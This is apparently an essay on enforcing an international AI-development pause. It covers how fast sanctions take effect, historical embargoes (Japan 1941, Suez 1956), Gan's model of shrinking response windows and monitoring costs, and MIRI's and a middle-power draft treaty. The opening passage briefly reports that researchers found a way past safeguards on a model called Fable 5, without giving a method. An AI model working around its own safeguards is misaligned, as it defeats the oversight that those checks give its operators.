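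The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Officials issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, not as a sanction against any country. It is still the best evidence of how fast such a penalty can take effect, because foreign users lost access to the models within hours of the letter. It also shows how much a hurried order can harm the sender's own side.

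Losing access to foreign models might not matter much to a violator close to the frontier. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that China was getting closer to a rival to Mythos and was already releasing publicly downloadable models comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A violator that used American models for much of its research, or trained its own models on their output, would lose more. But a government planning to break an agreement would probably try to end that dependence first.

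### Japan in 1941

Fast penalties can also provoke the violator into acting sooner. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same within days. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. U.S. officials refused to release the money to pay for oil, and the shipments stopped, although Washington had not announced a total oil embargo. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt wanted one.

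The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the Emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years, or 18 months if it went to war. It therefore had to decide long before the oil ran out. Suppose Japan needed enough for 12 months of fighting before captured oil fields could supply it (the 12 months is a guess for illustration). After t months of peace, its remaining stock would last

18 × (1 − t ÷ 24)

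months at war. This falls to 12 when t is eight, so Japan would have had to attack within eight months of the cut-off or give up the option. American shipbuilding and the winter weather made its leaders want to move sooner.

On 6 September, six weeks after the freeze, Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if talks showed no prospect of success by early October. They let that date pass, changed prime minister and kept negotiating. On 7 December, 19 weeks after the freeze, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its invasion of South-East Asia, where the Dutch colonies had the oil it needed.

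The embargo was one of several causes. Japan had been at war in China for four years and refused to withdraw, and its navy expected to fall further behind the American fleet every year. The United States had also been restricting exports of other goods since 1940, and those milder measures had not stopped Japan either. But the oil cut-off forced Japan to decide by a deadline in a dispute that might otherwise have dragged on.

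### When speed stops a violator

Fifteen years later, fast economic pressure helped to stop Britain. British and French forces began bombing Egypt on 31 October 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal. Investors sold pounds, Britain's dollar reserves fell, and the United States refused to support the International Monetary Fund loan that Britain needed. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. In early December it agreed to withdraw, and the loan followed within days. The financial pressure clearly contributed to the withdrawal, though historians still argue over how much it contributed to the ceasefire.

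Both countries were running out of something essential, Japan of oil and Britain of dollars. Japan could hope to capture oil, but holding the canal would not have given Britain dollars. Britain also knew what it had to do to get help, and its government could survive doing it, although the prime minister resigned in January. Japan's leaders, by contrast, thought that leaving China would ruin their country's position in Asia.

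A violator that expects decisive AI to end the penalties against it is in Japan's position, because it thinks going ahead will solve the problem the penalties created.

The choice between pausing to negotiate and going ahead can be put roughly as a sum. The violator does better to pause for another month if

q × R > (1 − q) × d × G.

Here q is the chance that talks succeed that month, and R is how much better a settlement would be than going ahead. G is again the value of success, and d is how much the chance of success falls during a month's pause. Suppose G is 100, R is 20, and d is three percentage points. If talks have a 10% chance of succeeding that month, the violator expects to gain 2 and lose 2.7 by pausing, so it goes ahead. If talks have a 20% chance, it expects to gain 4 and lose 2.4, so it waits.

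Penalties differ greatly in their effect on d. An embargo that drains the violator's fuel or foreign currency weakens it every month, so the violator has to act before it becomes too weak. Cutting off rented compute reduces the violator's chance of success on the first day, but the violator loses little more by waiting after that. A chip ban is more like the compute cut-off than the embargo, because a violator that stops for three months to negotiate still has nearly all its chips at the end.

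That changes if the senders also do something that makes waiting dangerous for the violator. If they restart their own AI projects, the violator's lead shrinks each month. If they visibly prepare to bomb its data centres, it may have only weeks to use them. In either case, the violator might save time by testing its AI less before running it, which raises the danger for everyone if the AI is hard to control.

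A violator might also try to seize what it can't buy. Taiwan's chip factories are the nearest equivalent to the Dutch oil fields, and China already claims the island. Capturing the factories would probably not produce many chips, since the factories need foreign machines, materials and engineers. But a violator could gain from destroying them if its rivals depended on them more than it did.

The senders should therefore start with penalties that reduce the violator's chance of success in one step, such as ending cloud access, and combine them with a complete ban on chips, memory and servicing. They should be more careful with measures that threaten to exhaust a country's fuel, food or money. If they use these, they need to offer terms the violator's leaders could accept and survive, and state how quickly supplies would resume.

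Penalties deter even better if the violator knows about them before it decides. Many of Japan's leaders had not expected such a complete oil cut-off when they sent troops into southern Indochina, so it could not have deterred them. Once it began, they were losing oil every day and would have had to retreat publicly to get it back. A government that hasn't yet broken an agreement isn't under that time pressure and can keep its supplies by continuing to comply.

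## Writing an agreement that leaves time for penalties

Governments can write penalties into the agreement so that a potential violator knows them in advance and nobody has to bargain over them later. Avoiding that bargaining lengthens the response window, which is the time other states have to act on a violation before it succeeds. Negotiators can lengthen it further by setting limits on AI well below the threshold, capping compute, and monitoring closely enough to find violations early.

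Without such terms a pause becomes easier to break the longer it lasts, even if everyone has complied so far.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan's model of November 2026 has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower improves its AI through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and must finish catching up through its own, slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close the gap.

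Now suppose that both countries pause and the follower later breaks the pause in secret.

1. While both comply, neither country's AI improves, so the follower stays the same distance behind.
2. Both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months.
3. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would run twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two.
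4. The later the follower starts to cheat, the sooner it catches up.

The violator would need 12 months if it cheated on the first day, 8.61 months if it waited a year, and 5.74 months if it waited two years. Anyone who compared only the two countries' AI would see no change during those two years.

In the model, the leader responds to cheating by restarting its own AI development, and sanctions play no part. The leader keeps its lead if it discovers the cheating and restarts before the follower catches up.

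### How long the pause can last

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two governments need, and whether they would pay for it. In arbitrary units, each government values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. A government that cheats ends up in a race if the other side finds out in time. If the chance of that is c, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2 × c,

which equals the 2.5 from complying when c is about 32%. So inspectors need at least a 32% chance of finding the violation before the follower catches up.

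A shorter window gives the governments less time to find a violation. At the start of the pause, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a violation can still deter cheating, because it might find one early. After two years, it would have to find one in 15 months on average. Better monitoring costs more, and neither government will spend more on monitoring than it gains by pausing instead of racing. In the example, the best monitoring they would pay for finds a violation in 18 months on average. That deters cheating only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which stops being true in month 18.9.

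If monitoring costs half as much, both governments can keep cooperating through month 31.8. After that, less of the planned 36-month pause remains than the follower would need, so the leader would restart on schedule anyway. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't cooperate at all. Delay also shortens cooperation. If the leader takes two months to restart after a discovery, the last month in which they can cooperate falls from 18.9 to 10.9.

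These dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2 without evidence. The 18.9-month figure also depends on the follower having a fixed 12 months to respond if the *leader* cheats. If that window shrinks as well, and a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends in month 12.4. Between two countries with equal AI and equal compute, cooperation never begins if a six-month lead is decisive.

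The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, because the follower wins its prize by overtaking the leader while the leader is paused. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. If the prize depended only on reaching that level first, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

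A 32% chance of discovery is also very low for anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, far more than either government in the example would pay for.

### Comparing the window with the sanctions delay

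In the invented case of a secret violation, sanctions took an average of 18 months to begin and 39 months to do serious damage. A follower that cheated on the first day of Gan's pause would catch up six months before sanctions began, and one that waited two years to cheat would catch up a year before. Sanctions therefore can't replace the threat to restart.

Economic penalties can add to deterrence, partly because the response window in the model closes when the follower catches up, and a violator that has caught up may still be far from the threshold. The delay before sanctions take effect should therefore be compared with the expected time until the violator reaches the threshold, which is longer than the response window.

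The other reason is that restarting is dangerous. In a scenario Gan uses, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the two governments can then cooperate only until month 10.4. An embargo harms the economies of both sides, but it doesn't require the countries imposing it to build the AI they fear.

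Growing compute shortens the expected arrival too. Gan has a formula for two equal countries that can be applied to any violator. If research speed doubles every year, a project that would take T years from the start of the pause takes

log₂(1 + (2ᵀ − 1) ÷ 2ᵈ)

years if it begins d years later.

| Violation begins | Expected arrival of 18 months | Expected arrival of 5 years | Expected arrival of 15 years |
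|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| After 1 year | 11 months | 4 years | 14 years |
| After 2 years | 7 months | 3.1 years | 13 years |
| After 5 years | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |

The middle column is the most worrying. A government that would face five years of sanctions at the start of a five-year pause, such as the one in *AI 2040*, would face at most one year by the end. The last column is the least reliable, because compute is unlikely to keep doubling every six months for decades.

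### Limits well below the threshold

A violator that has to start further from the threshold takes longer to reach it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for those above 10²². It also bans groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A project that stayed within that limit, running 16 H100s at half their maximum speed, would need about four years to do 10²⁴ calculations.

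The limits are low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous AI. Low limits mean that people lose the benefits of better models, and AI companies and their investors lose money. DeepSeek's R1 model already used about four times the banned amount of training.

One objection is that low limits do little to slow a state that openly seizes its own monitored data centres. With 100,000 H100s running at half speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, 100 times the limit, in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time may be too short as long as the chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep today's safe uses of AI, and they rely on strong verification and political will instead.

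Low limits would also have been more useful earlier. The draft is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and by late 2026 AI was already doing a substantial share of that research at the leading companies. Scher and colleagues note that once AI can automate this research, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it.

### Caps on compute

In Gan's model the window shrinks only because compute grows. If the parties stopped adding chips during the pause, a violator would take as long to catch up in the fifth year as in the first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on chip production, along with licences, export controls and a register of who holds the chips.

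Capping compute growth would be expensive, because the same chips run AI for customers. Compute that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and a complete cap would give up all of that. A partial cap would cost less and still help, because the pause lasts longer when compute grows more slowly. In Gan's model, the pause lasts only until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

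The main objection is that software keeps improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. They would therefore ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. But a few researchers with ordinary computers are much easier to hide than a data centre, so this ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a working system of deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good.

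Negotiators can instead lower the limits as software improves. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing this whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than earlier models needed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to 30 days before governments had to approve it. That would avoid months of negotiation, but companies would have to accept that an unelected official could make their work illegal overnight.

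### Monitoring that finds violations early

A fixed standard for detection becomes inadequate as the window shrinks. Suppose negotiators promise to find any violation within a year, as much warning as the Iran deal was supposed to give. In Gan's model, if the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier date for restarting.

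Scher and colleagues propose combining inspectors at data centres with satellite images, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal inspection request, up to 20 times a year.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to inspections than their cost. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. That concern could apply to data centres, which may also do military work. Gan's figures count only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risk, so real governments might accept less monitoring than those in the model.

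More monitoring also produces more false alarms, which Gan leaves out by assuming every finding is true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a country is cheating in a given month, and inspectors raise an alarm in 30% of months with cheating and 2% of months without it. Then only about 13% of alarms are correct.

Negotiators can also make the pause more valuable, so that governments are willing to pay for more monitoring. If both countries commit to the same safety research and let others check it, the pause becomes safer and a secret breakout less tempting. In Gan's example, this extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The follower catches up just as fast, but the governments can tolerate a shorter window.

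### Penalties fixed in advance

In the invented case, the senders spend about seven months on average deciding on sanctions and putting them into law. They could do most of this before anyone breaks the agreement by passing laws that take effect when a specified event occurs.

If an alarm were enough to trigger penalties, and alarms were as unreliable as in the example above, about seven in eight penalties would hit innocent countries. Requiring proof of a violation would be much safer for innocent countries, but proof takes time and the violator can dispute it. A good compromise is to penalise a refusal to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Everyone can see a refusal on the day it happens, and an innocent country can avoid the penalty by letting the inspectors in.

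Governments that fix penalties in advance give up the freedom to respond to circumstances. They might have to start an embargo during a recession, or over a breach they consider trivial. A violator could also learn exactly what triggers the penalties and stay just short of it.

The strongest objection is that no penalty is fully automatic, since officials still have to enforce it. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 without a new vote, but Russia and China denied that the sanctions existed and later vetoed the monitoring. An agreement that removes the need for a vote still can't make a reluctant government stop ships.

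Suppose these terms work well, so that inspectors find the violation in three months, a refusal settles who is responsible within another month, and the penalties start at once. Sanctions then begin after four months instead of just over 18, and the average delay before serious damage falls from just under 39 months to just over 24. Running down stocks and damaging an economy takes the remaining 20 months or so, which senders can shorten only by choosing faster penalties.

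The table uses the cost formula above to show how an earlier start would change the losses of three violators, each sure that success would end the penalties. The first two columns of losses assume sanctions that eventually cost 5% of GDP a year. The last column assumes an embargo that eventually costs 20%.

| Expected arrival | Loss before arrival if sanctions begin after 18 months | Loss if they begin after 4 months | Loss from the harsher embargo after 4 months |
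|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 5 years | 9.2% | 14.3% | 57% |
| 15 years | 57.5% | 63.3% | 253% |

Even the harsher embargo costs the 18-month violator only 5.7% of one year's GDP, which is unlikely to discourage a government that expects military supremacy. Banning chips early would do more, but a ban after 18 months would have no effect because the project would already be finished. If all the growth in the violator's compute comes from imported chips, a ban after four months extends the project from 18 months to between two and a half and three and a quarter years, depending on how fast software improves.

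Starting sanctions early adds proportionally the most to the losses of the five-year violator that is open to persuasion. The fifteen-year violator loses more than half a year's GDP in every column, so the agreement only needs to convince it that the sanctions will come and last.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused country has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaint goes to an executive council, which can order an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

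These deadlines are much shorter than those in most arms control agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the procedure partly copies, allows ten days for an explanation. But the draft's dispute procedure doesn't make sanctions automatic after a violation. It speeds up the argument over who is responsible, after which the council may call for sanctions and governments still have to agree on which ones to impose and for how long.

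The council's membership is a worse problem. Its first members would be the United States and China, and MIRI says the council would act by unanimous consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, much as it can at the UN Security Council.

Under the draft, however, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act without waiting for the council, normally starting with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If China cheated, the United States could impose sanctions the next day. But it would have to persuade each of its allies to join, and China could tell them that the council had not found a violation.

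*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would prevent any one country from blocking a decision. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can order an inspection, and members vote if they haven't reached consensus within 24 hours. This would be far better for catching a superpower that breaks the agreement. But the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them, and without them the agreement would cover little of the world's AI hardware.

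MIRI's penalties would probably work well against a country other than the United States or China. Both would want to stop the violator, which would depend on trade with at least one of them and would own few chips. It would probably expect to need five years or more to succeed, which is long enough for sanctions to hurt.

If the violator is one of the two founders, the outcome depends more on how soon it expects to have decisive AI. Sanctions would hardly matter to a founder that expected it in 18 months, and that founder would be unlikely to hand over its hardware because a council asked. A founder that expected to need five years might hold back if its rival had already announced heavy sanctions and lined up allies to join them. A founder that expected to need fifteen years would have good reason to comply, although it might also plan to wait until growing compute had shortened the project.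 The draft's limits on training and research would probably do more than its penalties to keep a founder's expected timeline long.

A state can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, during which it must help neutralise its large groups of chips. A government in a hurry would ignore this rule. But if it announced that it was leaving and kept inspectors away from its chips, the other parties would detect the violation within days instead of months.

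### The middle powers' scale of penalties

The middle-power proposal of 2025 addresses a different problem, which is that the United States and China might never sign it. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members, and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, it would cross a series of red lines, each bringing a heavier penalty, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together so that the target couldn't retaliate against one of them alone.

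This fixes the penalties in advance much more firmly than MIRI's draft does. If members followed through, they would save most of the seven months that senders spend deciding and making law. But detection might take longer, because a superpower outside the agreement has no duty to admit inspectors. Members would have to rely on spies, satellites and leaks to learn that it had crossed a line, so penalties would come later for a more secretive superpower.

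The basic export controls avoid that delay because they apply to all outsiders from the start. But an outsider faces them whether or not it crosses the first red line, so they don't discourage it from crossing. They can still slow its project, and they give it a reason to join the agreement.

The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. A coalition that size would have a smaller economy than the United States, which has about a quarter of world output. If the United States broke the agreement and every member cut off all trade with it, countries with more than half of the world's output could still trade with it. A small coalition could do much more damage to the AI project itself if it included the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply chipmaking machines and memory chips.

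For a violator 18 months from its goal, the first step therefore matters more than the last. Members would have to cut off chips and machines at the start, and isolation would come too late to do much harm. Long pauses between steps would also waste time. With six months between each of the four penalties, isolation would begin 18 months after the first. The proposal ties each step to the violator's conduct instead of the calendar, which is better, but a fast violator might cross several lines before anyone noticed it had crossed the first.

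The scale works best against a violator that expects to need about five years. Members would have time to reach the embargo, and the violator would endure it for several years. Members would also have time to recruit more countries, making the embargo harsher than the violator could have estimated when it started.

Lasting isolation would be very costly for a violator whose effort took fifteen years, but the violator would also have time to build its own chip industry and tempt members away one by one. It might reasonably doubt that dozens of governments would keep up a ruinous embargo through three or four elections.

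Both proposals also contemplate force as a last resort.

### Relief for a violator that stops

A violator has more reason to stop if it knows what it will get in return and when. MIRI's draft requires cyber and military operations to end without delay once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, or once the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware. The dispute procedure doesn't set the same conditions for ending sanctions, so a government that complied could be sure the operations would stop but not that the sanctions would be lifted. Negotiators could fix this by requiring sanctions to end under the same conditions.

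Under the middle-power proposal, a state escapes the penalties by joining the system of inspections. If a superpower joined, its rival would also face a much larger coalition, which makes joining more attractive than simply giving in, at least for the first superpower to join. But that superpower would have to stop its own AI project while its rival might still be close to the threshold, so it would need to believe that the larger coalition could act in time.

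Lifting sanctions should require as little new agreement as imposing them. If it takes a unanimous vote, one member can keep the sanctions in place, and a violator that expects this has less reason to stop. The agreement could instead end most sanctions 30 days after inspectors confirm that the work has stopped, unless a majority votes to keep them. A violator only months from its goal would need a faster incentive, such as access to frozen money on the day inspectors arrive.

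The senders should restore the supply of AI chips last. A violator that stops after a year keeps much of what its researchers have learned, and every shipment of new chips would shorten its next attempt.
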